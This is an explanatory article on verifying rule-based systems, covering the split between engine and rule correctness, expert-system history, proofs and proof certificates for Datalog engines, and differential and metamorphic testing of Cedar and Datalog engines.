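# Verifying rule-based systems: the separate demands on the rule engine and on the rules

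## What a rule-based system is and what its correctness is said to require

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then statements, or rules, to the facts of a case. A benefits office might use one to decide who qualifies for a payment, a bank to screen loan applications, or a clinic to work out a drug dose. Programmers keep the rules in a separate list, the rule set, instead of scattering the tests and formulas for a decision through the code as they do in ordinary software. A specialist in the subject can, at least in principle, read and correct the rule set. A general-purpose program, the rule engine, applies the rule set to the input facts, which are the data about each case, such as a patient's blood count or an applicant's income.

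The design became popular with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Their builders called the rule set a knowledge base and the engine an inference engine. MYCIN, one of the best known, was a Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the project, sets out the mechanism in four lines: if A, then B; if B, then C; A is true; therefore C. An engine can work through such a chain from either end. In forward chaining, it starts from A and applies rules until it reaches C. In backward chaining, MYCIN's usual method, it starts with C as a hypothesis, looks for a rule that would establish C, then for one that would establish B, and finally asks the physician whether A is true. Both methods use the same logic but lead to very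 different conversations with the physician.

The Stanford group could remove MYCIN's medical knowledge because it was separate from the reasoning. The result was EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", which *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes as MYCIN without its domain knowledge. Other teams could then add their own rules.

"Rule engine" is a loose term. JBoss's documentation for the Drools engine uses it for any system that applies rules, in any form, to data to produce outcomes, and gives the example of a book that shows how to generate Visual Basic code from validation rules held in a database. An interpreter keeps the rules as data and reads them for each case, so an edit takes effect with the next case. A compiler, as in the book's example, translates the rules once into a program that then decides cases without using the original rules. Some products fall between the two.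 Red Hat's *Advantages of a Rule Engine* describes a knowledge base as a collection of compiled rules, which the engine then runs.

Whether the rules are interpreted or compiled affects where a tester needs to look for errors. An interpreter can misapply a rule while deciding a case, whereas a compiler can mistranslate it beforehand. The compiler also produces code that a tester can examine separately. With a compiler, someone can also edit the rules and forget to recompile them. From here on, "engine" means everything between the written rules and the answer, whether the rules are interpreted or compiled.

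### Two rules and two faults

A benefits office, for example, might have two rules. Rule 1 grants the benefit if income is below 1,000. Rule 2 refuses it if savings exceed 16,000.

These rules alone do not decide every application. An applicant with an income of 900 and savings of 20,000 matches both rules, and one with an income of 1,500 and savings of 5,000 matches neither. The rules give one definite answer for every applicant if the rule language has the conventions that a refusal overrides a grant and that an application fails when no rule grants it. Conventions like these belong to the rule semantics, which defines what a rule set concludes from given facts and is stated independently of any one engine.

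Suppose next that a programmer working on the engine implemented the rule language's "below" as "at most". An applicant with an income of exactly 1,000 and modest savings now gets the benefit despite being ineligible under the rules. Nobody will find this error by rereading the rules, because the rules are correct. The same error will affect every other rule set that uses "below".

The second fault is in the rules. The engine works perfectly, but the law sets the limit at 1,200 and whoever wrote rule 1 put 1,000. The office therefore turns away an applicant on 1,100 who is entitled to the money, and no work on the engine will reveal the mistake.

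| Case (savings of 5,000 throughout) | What the rules prescribe | What the engine returns | The right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 900, no fault | grant | grant | grant |
| Income 1,000, engine fault, true limit 1,000 | refuse | grant | refuse |
| Income 1,100, rule fault, true limit 1,200 | refuse | refuse | grant |

Boundary errors are easy to make, even in a guide to verification. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995), a draft guide from the US roads agency, contains a sample proof that a small investment-advice system recommends a bank account to anyone with less than $3,000 saved. The proof uses the rule that if X is at most C, then X is less than C, which is false when X equals C. The proof's result still holds because it requires only the converse, that if X is less than C, then X is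 at most C. But an engine that used the rule as printed would make the same mistake as the benefits office.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation, though outsiders tend to use the words interchangeably. Verification is checking that a system agrees with its specification, or at least is free of internal faults, while validation is checking that it gives the right answers for its real purpose. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, repeat the usual slogan that verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system.

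In *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a report for NASA, Morell (1989) concludes from the definitions that nobody can verify a program without documentation, since there is nothing to compare it with, but users can still validate it by trying it out. Morell adds that knowledge bases too often have no specification, partly because developers argue that writing one would take more work than writing the rules.

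An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. In *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) liken verification to validity and validation to soundness. Their example is the argument that all animals are birds, all dogs are animals, and therefore all dogs are birds. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. An engine given those premises should conclude that dogs are birds, and if it did not, the engine would need repair.

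Engines are generally verified, because the rule semantics serves as their specification, but rules can be both verified and validated. If the benefits office has the statute, it can verify rule 1 by comparing it with the text line by line. It can also look for contradictions among its own rules without consulting the law. The Federal Highway Administration accordingly puts the completeness of the knowledge base under verification, together with the behaviour of the engine, and the correctness of the knowledge base under validation. Whether a fault lies in the engine or the rules is therefore a separate question from what the system is checked against, which is the difference between verification and validation.

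### The standard of 1982

In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe drew an early and much-cited distinction between checking the rules and checking the engine in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. The paper describes their work on ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised physicians treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. They wrote that builders of such a system must ensure that it gives accurate advice, which involves two distinct checks. The first is that the knowledge base "contains all necessary information", and the second is that the program can interpret and apply this information correctly.

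Suwa and colleagues then set aside the second component as ordinary program debugging and devoted the article to the first, for which they had built an automatic rule checker. The choice made sense at the time, because debugging programs was familiar work, but hardly anyone knew how to debug what an expert had told a programmer. They describe how errors can enter the rules when the expert is mistaken, when the expert and the programmer misunderstand each other without noticing, or when somebody mistypes a rule.

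In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1984), a book chapter based on an earlier article, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe ask for a check that the knowledge base "is correct". The article had asked only that it contain what was necessary. The chapter's standard is better. The benefits office's rules, with their limit of 1,000, are complete in the sense that they give every applicant an answer, but they wrongly turn away people on 1,100.

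Later guidance kept the division between the engine and the rules. In the 1990s, EPRI, the American electric power industry's research institute, and the US nuclear regulator jointly funded the *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* for use in nuclear plants. The guidelines prescribe different packages of checks for a knowledge base, a piece of conventional software, and an "inference engine or other highly reusable element". The packages also vary with the stage of development and how much depends on the system.

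### The argument in symbols

Behind the two-part standard lies a short argument. Let R be a rule set and x the input facts of a case. Then define three answers:

- E(R, x) is the answer the engine returns.
- M(R, x) is the answer the rule semantics prescribes.
- D(x) is the right answer in the domain.

The engine condition is that the engine's answer E(R, x) equals the prescribed answer M(R, x) for every rule set R in the language and every case x. The rules condition is that M(R, x) equals the right answer D(x) for every x in scope, where the scope is the range of cases for which the system is meant to be correct. If both conditions hold, then E(R, x) = M(R, x) = D(x) for every x in scope, so the system is correct throughout its scope.

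This deduction is valid because it uses only the fact that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but its terms need care. People's doubts are about whether real engines and real rules can be separated so cleanly.

M is the least visible of the three and the most important. Anyone can run the engine and see E, whereas M exists only if somebody has written down what the rules mean. If nobody has, and the developers take a rule set to mean whatever their engine makes of it, then E = M is true by definition and can't show whether the engine is correct. The engine that lets in the applicant on exactly 1,000 would count as correct, and whoever wrote rule 1 would have to discover that "below" means "at most". Expert systems had this problem in practice. O'Keefe and O'Leary remark that specifications of what an inference engine does are rare.

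Equality is also a strict demand because it rules out missing conclusions as well as false ones. The Federal Highway Administration expects testers to catch a false inference more readily than an omitted one. This is plausible because testers can see a false conclusion on the screen but not a missing one.

D does not involve R. The right answer does not depend on how anyone has written the rules, so nobody can settle the rules condition by studying the rule set alone. Morell illustrates this with a knowledge base about football players which records that Joe is male and that Joe is pregnant. The first entry is false if "Joe" refers to a woman called Josephine, and the second is false if it refers to the quarterback Joe Montana. To find out which entry is false, one has to look outside the knowledge base to learn who Joe is.

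Among the older sources, the same report comes closest to this argument. Morell treats the rules as the axioms of a logical system and the engine as its rules of inference, and adds an interpretation that maps the symbols to things in the world. The rules and the engine "can be independently wrong". If the knowledge base, under that interpretation, satisfies a complete description of the domain, and someone has proved the engine correct, then whatever the system derives will agree with the domain. Morell also notes that anyone with a complete description in a suitable form could give it directly to an engine and would not need a separate rule set, except perhaps for speed. In practice people check the rules against a partial description, so the condition on the rules holds only for what that description covers.

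The rules condition is harder to meet in some domains than in others. For a benefits office, D is what the law provides, and although lawyers may dispute hard cases, the income limit is a number in a statute. For a diagnostic program, D is what is actually wrong with the patient, which even the best specialist sometimes fails to determine. O'Keefe and O'Leary attribute this to an expert system being both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge, and no model is perfect. The Federal Highway Administration gives the example of Euclidean and spherical geometry, which are both free of contradiction, though the first suits everyday life and the second long-distance navigation. A rule set built on either would satisfy the rules condition for one range of cases and fail it for the other.

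### Why the division appeals

Separating the two conditions is attractive in practice because they differ in scope. The engine condition covers every rule set in the language and mentions no domain, so it needs to be established only once, and the result holds for the benefits office, the bank and the clinic as long as the engine stays the same. The rules condition concerns one rule set in one domain. If the office raises its limit from 1,000 to 1,050, the engine condition is unaffected, but M changes for everyone with an income from 1,000 up to 1,050, and somebody must check again whether it matches D. The work need not start from scratch each time, since a good tool can limit some of the checks to the rules that an edit affects, as ONCOCIN's did.

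Separating the rules from the engine suits how organisations work, because people who know the subject change the rules often, while programmers seldom need to change the engine. It can also lead people to skip verifying the engine. Morell writes that an off-the-shelf engine requires no verification, and O'Keefe and O'Leary report a general supposition that the developer of a commercial expert-system package has already verified its engine. This makes another company responsible for the engine's correctness without showing that the engine is correct. A fault in the engine can also do more damage than a fault in any single rule. Morell says that a fault in a custom-built engine can affect all processing even if the knowledge base is perfect.

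For applications that need very high reliability, the Federal Highway Administration asked for a formal proof of correctness based on the engine's source code, rather than an assumption that the engine is correct. It acknowledged that in 1995 such a proof was practical only for small, simple engines.

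## Proving that an engine's conclusions follow from its rules

The Federal Highway Administration judged such proofs practical only for small engines. Researchers have since produced them for engines that run Datalog, a rule language for querying databases and analysing software. Datalog is useful for showing what a proof of the engine condition involves, because its rule semantics can be stated in a few sentences.

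A Datalog fact such as edge(a, b) consists of a relation and the things it holds between, in this case an arrow from node a to node b of a graph. Take a graph with three nodes and two arrows, edge(a, b) and edge(b, c), and two rules that find every pair of nodes with a path between them:

- The edge rule: trans(x, y) if edge(x, y).
- The chaining rule: trans(x, z) if trans(x, y) and trans(y, z).

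The letters x, y and z are variables, and replacing them with particular nodes gives an instance of the rule. The two edge facts are the input, which Datalog users call the database. The edge rule yields trans(a, b) and trans(b, c) from these facts, and the chaining rule then yields trans(a, c). Basic Datalog has no "not", and its rules cannot create new objects, so a finite database has only finitely many possible conclusions.

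### Two definitions of what follows

The first definition uses sets of facts. A set is closed under the rules if it contains the conclusion of every rule instance whose conditions are all in the set. A closed set that includes the database is a model. The example has many models. One consists of the two edges and the three trans facts above. Another adds trans(a, a) and is still closed, because chaining trans(a, a) with the other facts gives nothing new. But no path leads from a to a, so trans(a, a) should not count as a conclusion. Datalog's semantics therefore uses the least model, which every other model contains.

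A smallest model always exists. *Datalog*, a chapter of the database textbook by Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, proves this by keeping only the facts common to all models. If these facts include the conditions of a rule instance, every model includes those conditions and therefore the conclusion, so the conclusion is also common to all models. The common facts thus form a model, and no model is smaller.

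The second definition uses proofs. A fact follows from the rules and the database if it has a proof tree, with the fact itself at the root, database facts at the leaves, and every other node obtained from its children by an instance of a rule. This is the tree for trans(a, c):

```
trans(a, c)
├── trans(a, b)
│   └── edge(a, b)
└── trans(b, c)
    └── edge(b, c)
```

The two definitions give the same set of facts. Any fact with a proof tree belongs to every model, because every model includes the database facts at the leaves and, by closure, any node whose children it contains. Conversely, the facts with proof trees themselves form a model. A database fact has a one-node tree, and if all the conditions of a rule instance have trees, placing the conclusion above them makes a tree for the conclusion. The least model therefore contains only facts with proof trees. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning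 with Lean*, Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) wrote both definitions in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks mathematical proofs, and proved them equivalent.

The textbook's third definition is a procedure that applies every rule to the database, adds the results, and repeats until a round adds nothing. This is closer than the first two definitions to what a forward-chaining engine does. In the example, the first round adds trans(a, b) and trans(b, c), the second adds trans(a, c), and the third adds nothing. The procedure also ends at the least model.

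The engine condition requires an engine to be sound, meaning that it returns only facts in the least model, and complete, meaning that it returns all of them.

### Verifying the whole engine

One way to establish the engine condition is to write the engine inside a proof assistant and prove a theorem about its output that holds for every rule set and database. French researchers did this in 2017 with Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. They proved that their engine always stops and returns the least model, and extended the work to a form of negation. The engine was more a demonstration than a tool for large databases. *Certified Graph View Maintenance with Regular Datalog* (Bonifati, Dumbrava and Gallego Arias, 2018) calls it a "toy engine".

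Bonifati and colleagues built on its ideas to verify an engine for Regular Datalog, a narrower language in which the only recursion is built-in path-finding. Their engine keeps stored query results up to date as a graph changes. When someone adds arrows, it can look only for conclusions that use at least one new fact, but when someone deletes a fact on which a rule depends, it recomputes that rule's conclusions from scratch. The proof has to cover both cases. The Coq development took 1,062 lines of definitions and 734 lines of proof. On synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, updating took less time than recomputing everything, by 13 to 16 per cent on the denser benchmark and 25 to 42 per cent on the sparser one.

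Their main theorem, which they call soundness, is that the updated set of facts satisfies the rules. This is closer to what is usually called completeness, because a set that includes the database and is closed under the rules contains the whole least model but may also contain other facts. The theorem as stated would hold even for an engine that added an unjustified fact like trans(a, a), provided the enlarged set remained closed, though nothing in the engine's design suggests that it adds such facts. The 2017 proofs exclude this possibility because they also cover minimality.

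Proofs of this kind can also cover the steps that prepare rules for an engine. *Developing and Certifying Datalog Optimizations in Coq/MathComp* (Bégay, Crégut and Monin, 2021) uses the 2017 definitions to prove that two automatic rewritings leave a program's conclusions unchanged. The work started from a tool for checking telecoms networks, whose engine was fast only on long, specialised rules. Rewriting general rules into that form by hand was error-prone. One of the automatic rewritings replaces a rule with a separate copy for each value that a variable might take, so a rule about X becomes three rules if X can only be 1, 2 or 3. Such a rewriting falls under the engine condition because it comes between the written rules and the answer. The proofs do not cover the engine that runs the rewritten rules.

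Engines for more expressive rule languages are harder to verify. An existential rule can conclude that something exists without naming it, for example that every employee has a manager. If managers are employees too, an engine may go on adding new managers forever. *The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) formalises the chase, the standard procedure for applying these rules, in about 19,000 lines of Lean. Its central result is that the chase produces a universal model, the counterpart of Datalog's least model, which satisfies the rules and implies nothing more than they require. When rules offer alternatives, the chase produces a set of such models. The library could serve as a foundation for a verified engine. Experts' published mistakes about the chase partly motivated the work. For example, there is a counterexample to the original proof idea behind a 2017 test for rule sets on which the chase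 never stops. Fully verifying a state-of-the-art system remains, in Gerlach's words, "extremely challenging".

The difficulty is mostly speed. Engines such as Nemo and Soufflé can derive millions of conclusions on ordinary hardware, using intricate optimisations that their developers keep changing. Testers have found errors in such engines. According to Tantow and colleagues, the verified prototypes cannot yet handle inputs as large as optimised engines can, and rewriting an optimised engine in Lean would probably make it much slower.

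### Checking one conclusion at a time

Tantow and colleagues therefore leave the fast engine unverified and check its answers instead. The engine supplies a certificate with each conclusion, in this case a proof tree, and a small independent program checks whether the tree is valid. They wrote this checker in Lean and proved it correct. Several engines can already print such proofs, because users want to know where a conclusion came from.

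Suppose an engine returns trans(a, c) with the tree shown earlier. The checker begins at the root, where it must check that trans(a, c) follows from trans(a, b) and trans(b, c). It looks for rules with the same sequence of relations, which is trans, trans, trans. The chaining rule has that sequence, while the edge rule has only trans, edge.

The checker next needs a substitution, an assignment of nodes to variables that turns the chaining rule into exactly this step. It builds one by comparing the rule with the step, starting from the conclusion:

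| Part of the chaining rule | Fact in the tree | Effect on the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| trans(x, z) | trans(a, c) | x becomes a, z becomes c |
| trans(x, y) | trans(a, b) | x is already a, y becomes b |
| trans(y, z) | trans(b, c) | y is already b, z is already c |

No variable has had to take two values, so the step is valid. The checker then moves to the children and treats them in the same way. The edge rule, with x as a and y as b, accounts for trans(a, b), and with x as b and y as c it accounts for trans(b, c). Only the leaves remain. The checker looks up edge(a, b) and edge(b, c) in the database, finds both, and accepts the tree. (It would also accept a leaf that comes from a rule with no conditions.)

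If the tree had contained trans(c, c) instead of trans(b, c), y would have had to be both b and c, and the checker would have rejected the step. Tantow and colleagues tried a cruder error on a larger graph by altering a valid proof so that trans(a, d) rested on three facts instead of two. The checker reported no match, since neither rule has three conditions. It also rejects correct steps if a node's children are not in the same order as the rule's conditions. This does not let a faulty proof through, and the engines Tantow and colleagues know of keep to the order anyway.

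The Lean proof shows that the checker accepts a tree exactly when the tree meets the formal definition. Because the two definitions of Datalog agree, the conclusion of an accepted tree belongs to the least model, no matter how the engine found it.

A certificate gives a narrower guarantee than a verified engine, because it covers only one conclusion from one rule set and one database. However, the checker needs no new proof when developers optimise the engine, while a verified engine needs one after every change to its code. If the engine draws a wrong conclusion, the checker rejects the certificate. For applications where checking every conclusion would take too long, Tantow and colleagues suggest checking examples until users have enough confidence in the engine. This is a form of testing, and it proves only the conclusions checked.

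In *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean*, Shahin (2026) does without the separate checker. Shahin encodes the facts and rules as Lean axioms and each query as a theorem. Lean searches for a proof by backward chaining, and its type checker then verifies any proof it finds. By default the search stops at depth 6, so failing to find a proof does not show that the queried fact is false.

### Why proof trees can grow so large

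A tree has to repeat the proof of a fact wherever it uses the fact. Tantow and colleagues show how bad this can get by replacing the chaining rule with three others:

- trans(x, z) if t(x, y) and u(x, y) and edge(y, z).
- t(x, y) if trans(x, y).
- u(x, y) if trans(x, y).

The relations t and u are copies of trans, so the rules find the same paths as before. But to prove that a path of three arrows exists, the tree needs both a t fact and a u fact about the path of two arrows, each with its own complete proof. Every further arrow more than doubles the tree. It has 2 nodes for one arrow, 8 for two, 20 for three, and 3,145,724 for twenty.

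In a proof graph, each fact appears once, and several steps can point to it. The t fact and the u fact share one proof of the shorter path. Each further arrow adds only four nodes, so the graph has 78 nodes at twenty arrows.

Sharing makes circular reasoning possible. In the original example, "trans(a, a) follows from trans(a, a) and trans(a, a)" is a correct instance of the chaining rule, with a in place of all three variables, so a graph in which trans(a, a) points to itself would pass any check that looked at one step at a time. The checker therefore also has to make sure that the graph has no cycles. For an unordered graph, it follows the links backwards from each fact and reports an error if it meets a fact already on its current path. In the ordered format, each fact may refer only to facts earlier in the list, which rules out cycles. An engine should be able to supply that order easily,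 since it derived the facts in that order.

Tantow and colleagues tested all three formats on proofs from Nemo, using a mid-range laptop and averaging the checking times over five runs:

| Task | Nemo's time | Proof size: trees, graph, ordered graph | Checking time: trees, graph, ordered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 1,000 arrows, one conclusion | 59 s | 320 KB, 515 KB, 320 KB | 0.1 s, 0.1 s, 0.1 s |
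| Chain of 100 arrows, all 5,050 conclusions | under 0.1 s | 53 MB, 1.7 MB, 564 KB | 2.7 s, 0.2 s, 0.1 s |
| Doubling rules, chain of 20 arrows, one conclusion | under 0.1 s | 313 MB, 16 KB, 12 KB | 16 s, under 0.1 s, under 0.1 s |
| Medical ontology GALEN, 1,000 random conclusions | 7.8 s | 8.7 MB, 9.9 MB, 4.4 MB | 0.3 s, 0.4 s, 0.2 s |

Only the last row is a real-world task. It uses rules to determine which concepts in GALEN, a large catalogue of medical concepts, are special cases of others. Trees did almost as well as graphs on this task because the proofs were shallow, even though the input and rules together yield more than 1.8 million facts. Nemo's times leave out the time spent recording the proofs, so the table understates how much time certificates would add in a working system.

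The experiments also skipped a step described above. The proof files didn't list the database facts separately, and the checker treated every node without predecessors as a database fact, so it would have accepted a proof that used an edge missing from the database. Tantow and colleagues say that an explicit list would be better for production use.

### Conclusions that the engine leaves out

Certificates can establish that an engine's output is sound, but not that it is complete. Suppose the engine returns trans(a, b) and trans(b, c) but omits trans(a, c). Both returned conclusions have valid certificates, but there is no certificate to check for the missing one.

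The other half comes from checking that the output is closed under the rules. Tantow and colleagues include a program for this, also verified in Lean. For each rule, it tries to match the conditions in turn with facts in the output. For the chaining rule, it might match trans(x, y) with trans(a, b), which makes y stand for b, and then match trans(b, z) with trans(b, c). The conclusion is then trans(a, c), and if that fact is not in the output, the program reports an unsatisfied rule. If a condition matches no fact, the program drops that partial match at once. This check is enough because, by a lemma in *Datalog*, a set of facts is a model exactly when applying the rules to it once adds nothing new. The program therefore doesn't have to repeat the rounds by which the engine reached its answer.

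Let E be the set of facts in the engine's output, including the database, and M the least model. If every fact in E has a valid certificate, then E contains nothing outside M. If E is closed under the rules, then E is a model, so it contains all of M. Together the two checks give E = M, which is the engine condition for this rule set and this database. Both checks are necessary, because the output that lacks trans(a, c) fails only the closure check, and the output with trans(a, a) added fails only the certificate check.

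The argument works only if E includes the whole database. The empty set is closed under the edge rule and the chaining rule, because neither has anything to apply to. Tantow and colleagues' program collects its facts from the proofs it receives, so if an engine missed an edge and every conclusion that depends on it, the closure check would find nothing wrong. Someone has to compare the facts with the database separately. Tantow and colleagues describe the program as a first version without the optimisations that large outputs would need.

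Completeness matters most when a decision depends on the absence of a fact. The benefits office in the earlier example refuses an application when no rule grants it. If the engine fails to derive that an applicant qualifies, the office refuses someone entitled to the money. Datalog's semantics includes the same convention, called the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that cannot be proved as false.

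If a rule language allows negation, an engine that misses a true fact can also derive a false one. In a network rule given by Bégay and colleagues, a packet takes a route if the route matches the packet and no better matching route exists. An engine that misses the better route will conclude that the packet takes the worse one. Many engines permit only stratified negation, in which rules are arranged in layers and a rule may negate only what lower layers have finished computing. A certificate for a conclusion that relies on negation would have to account for every possible better route, which is much more work than citing the few facts that support an ordinary conclusion. The verified engine of 2017 handles stratified negation, but no certificate checker did when Tantow and colleagues published in 2025.

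### What users still have to trust

A machine-checked proof concerns the mathematical objects inside the proof assistant, and several things connect those objects to a real decision.

Tantow and colleagues say that certificates cannot cover the reading of rules and facts from their original sources. The Lean checker gets the rules and proofs from a file that Python scripts produce from Nemo's output. If the scripts garble a proof, the checker will most likely reject it. But if the scripts or the file reader change "below 1,000" to "below 10,000" in a rule, the checker will accept conclusions that follow from the wrong rule.

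Users also rely on the core of the proof assistant, the part that accepts or rejects proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, a proof is an object of that type, and the core checks that the object has that type. A bug in the core could make it accept a false theorem. But the core does not rely on the rest of Lean being correct, including the programs that help people find proofs, because it checks whatever they produce.

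Users must also trust the compiler, because people prove theorems about source code but computers run its translation. Bonifati and colleagues used Coq's extraction mechanism to turn their engine into an OCaml program, and they assume that extraction preserves its meaning. They also assume that the component that computes paths is correct, and hoped to replace it with a verified one. Running the Lean checker similarly requires trust in Lean's compiler. With certificates, however, users need to trust the compilation of only the small checker, not the engine, so an error in compiling Nemo would show up as a bad proof.

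No proof assistant can check that the formal definition of the language is the intended one, because every proof assumes it. Bonifati and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case where "satisfies the program" was defined to be always true, their theorem would hold for any engine and "would become meaningless". They kept their definitions close to ordinary mathematical notation so that people outside the field could read them. Tantow and colleagues added further protection by proving two definitions equivalent, since a mistake in one would probably make the proof fail. The proof does not protect against a mistake in what the definitions share, such as the definition of a rule instance. If the Lean definition of Datalog differs there from the language that Nemo's users think they are writing, the checker may reject answers they consider right or accept answers they consider wrong. Someone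 who knows the language has to read the definition to find out why.

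## Testing an engine and the code it produces

Developers who can neither prove an engine correct nor check a certificate for every answer have to test it. A test needs an expected answer, and testers call its source an oracle. For the engine condition, the expected answer is M, the answer that the rule semantics prescribes. A person can work out M for a three-node graph, but modern tools generate millions of test cases, so the oracle has to be automatic too. Amazon got an oracle for its access-control language, Cedar, by writing the engine twice.

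### Permit and forbid in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what in an application. Its users call the rules policies. The application sends each request to the engine, which answers "allow" or "deny". Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, illustrate the language with TinyTodo, an application for shared to-do lists. A policy like this one lets users do anything to a list they own:

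```
permit(principal, action, resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The principal is the user making the request, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to act on. Policies that begin with "forbid" take access away. In TinyTodo, one policy permits every user to create lists and another forbids interns from creating them. When an intern named Aaron tries to create a list, both policies match, and Cedar denies the request because a forbid always overrides a permit. Cedar also denies any request that no policy permits. The benefits office needed the same two conventions for its rules to give every applicant a definite answer.

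A policy can also fail during evaluation. If a resource has no owner, the policy above refers to something that does not exist, and Cedar ignores the policy for that request. Ignoring a broken permit can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a broken forbid may let a request through. Cedar therefore comes with a validator, which compares policies with a description of the application's data and catches mistakes such as "resource.pwner" before anyone relies on the policy. (A separate tool analyses what a set of policies allows, which is a check on the rules and not on the engine.)

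### A second engine in Lean

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote Cedar's semantics as a program in Lean. This model gives Cedar an M that people can read and computers can run. Its central step, which takes only a few lines, collects the permits and forbids that the request satisfies and allows the request if there is at least one permit and no forbid. The model has 1,673 lines. The production engine, written in the programming language Rust, has 15,693, partly because it includes optimisations, helpful error messages and, unlike the model, a parser, which reads the text of a policy.

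The team then proved theorems about the model. They showed, for example, that a satisfied forbid always leads to a refusal and that the order of the policies never affects the decision. Another theorem shows that the engine can safely save time by skipping policies that are irrelevant to a request. The hardest proof shows that if a request fits the description of the data, a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as an attempt to test whether one user is "less than" another.

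Modelling and proof exposed four bugs, all in the validator. Lean requires a proof that a recursive function always finishes, and while writing that proof, the team found that their definition of the validator could run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug, and Disselkoen and colleagues think it would have been hard to find that way because so few inputs trigger it. The team found the other three bugs while trying to prove that policies the validator accepts cause no type errors.

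All these theorems are about the Lean functions. The Rust engine is a separate program, and it could allow a request that the model refuses even though the theorems are true. The team therefore chose to test whether the Rust engine agrees with the model. They had considered two alternatives. One was to write the production engine in Lean too, prove it equivalent to the model, and run the C code that Lean's compiler generates. But Lean has few libraries and few experienced programmers, and anyone investigating a failure might have to trace it through the generated C. The other was to prove the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 the tools for this could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

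### What the comparison found

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two programs and looks for different outputs. Cedar's test system runs each kind of test for six hours a day and generates millions of inputs for most of them. Where the model has no counterpart to a piece of Rust code, as with the parser, the team uses property-based testing, which checks that the code's output has some required property. For example, printing a policy as text and reading it back should give the same policy. The two methods found 21 bugs:

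| What the test checks | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rust and Lean make the same decision on a request | 6 | Rust accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and Lean did not |
| Rust and Lean validators agree about a policy | 4 | Rust wrongly rejected some policies when the data description left a type unspecified |
| A policy survives printing and reading back | 6 | The printer sometimes left out the brackets that a negation needed |
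| A policy survives automatic formatting | 2 | The formatter deleted comments |
| A policy that the validator accepts causes no type error | 3 | The validator ignored part of the names of some types |

Only the first two rows, with ten bugs, come from comparing Rust with Lean. A disagreement does not show which program is wrong. In one of the six decision bugs, the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid abbreviation in the newer kind of internet address. In another, the two programs measured string length differently. Length could be counted in bytes, Unicode code points or the characters a reader sees, which give different results for some text. Nobody had decided which unit the language should use, so there was no M for either program to match. The team eventually removed the feature from the language because they decided it would confuse users more than it helped them.

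Test results depend heavily on the inputs. If a generator picks policies, users and requests independently, most policies refer to things that do not exist, and the tests mainly exercise error-handling code. Cedar's main generator therefore creates a description of the data first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests about that data. Even so, in a typical run, 35.5 per cent of the conditions it produced consisted only of "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced this to 9.7 per cent.

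Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. In the most worrying one, the Rust engine implemented "in" incorrectly. Policies use this operator to check whether a user belongs to a group, so a mistake in it could let an intern past a rule that forbids interns. The generators never produced an input that revealed the error. They also produced only grammatical policies, so they could not expose a parser that crashed on malformed ones. Testing would also miss a misunderstanding shared by the people who wrote the model and the people who wrote the Rust, since the two programs would agree. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon releases no new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

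### Testing an engine against itself

Testers can compare the many existing Datalog engines with one another instead of writing a second engine, but a test of features specific to one engine often cannot run on another. Datalog has no standard syntax, and Zhang, Wang and Rigger (2024) point out in *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* that the engines share only core features.

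Mansur, Christakis and Wüstholz (2021), in *Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines*, avoided the problem by running two related programs on the same engine. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes a program in a way whose effect on the output is predictable, even if the output itself is not. Take the edge rule from the previous section, trans(x, y) if edge(x, y), and add a condition:

- trans(x, y) if edge(x, y) and edge(w, y).

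The added condition requires only that some arrow leads to y. The arrow from x already does, so the output must stay the same. Adding edge(y, x) instead would limit the rule to arrows with a return arrow, so the output could shrink but not grow. Some other changes can only enlarge the output, such as replacing trans(y, z) with trans(w, z) in the chaining rule. The two paths then no longer have to meet, which adds trans(b, b) to the correct answer on the three-node graph. If the engine's outputs before and after a change are not related as expected, at least one of them is wrong.

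A tester can use a theorem from database theory to determine which relation to expect. Rule A gives every conclusion of rule B, whatever the data, exactly when substituting variables in A can turn its conclusion into B's conclusion and each of its conditions into one of B's. Substituting x for w turns the longer edge rule into the original, so the longer rule gives every conclusion the original does. It gives no others, because it contains all the original's conditions.

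Mansur and colleagues built these changes into a tool called queryFuzz, which also generates the programs it changes. They began testing the engine Soufflé in May 2020 and in December added DDlog and µZ, the Datalog engine inside the SMT solver Z3. By February 2021 they had found 13 bugs that produced wrong answers (eight in Soufflé, four in µZ and one in DDlog), and the developers had confirmed them all. Other people reported only three such bugs in these engines over the same period. The tool also found 14 other bugs, mostly crashes.

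In one µZ test, the correct output was the single number 25, but after queryFuzz added redundant conditions, µZ returned the numbers from 7 to 63. DDlog counts how many times it has derived each fact. In the DDlog bug, redundant conditions multiplied these counts until one no longer fitted into 32 bits, and the engine returned an empty output. Neither engine reported an error, so an ordinary user would have had little reason to suspect the answer.

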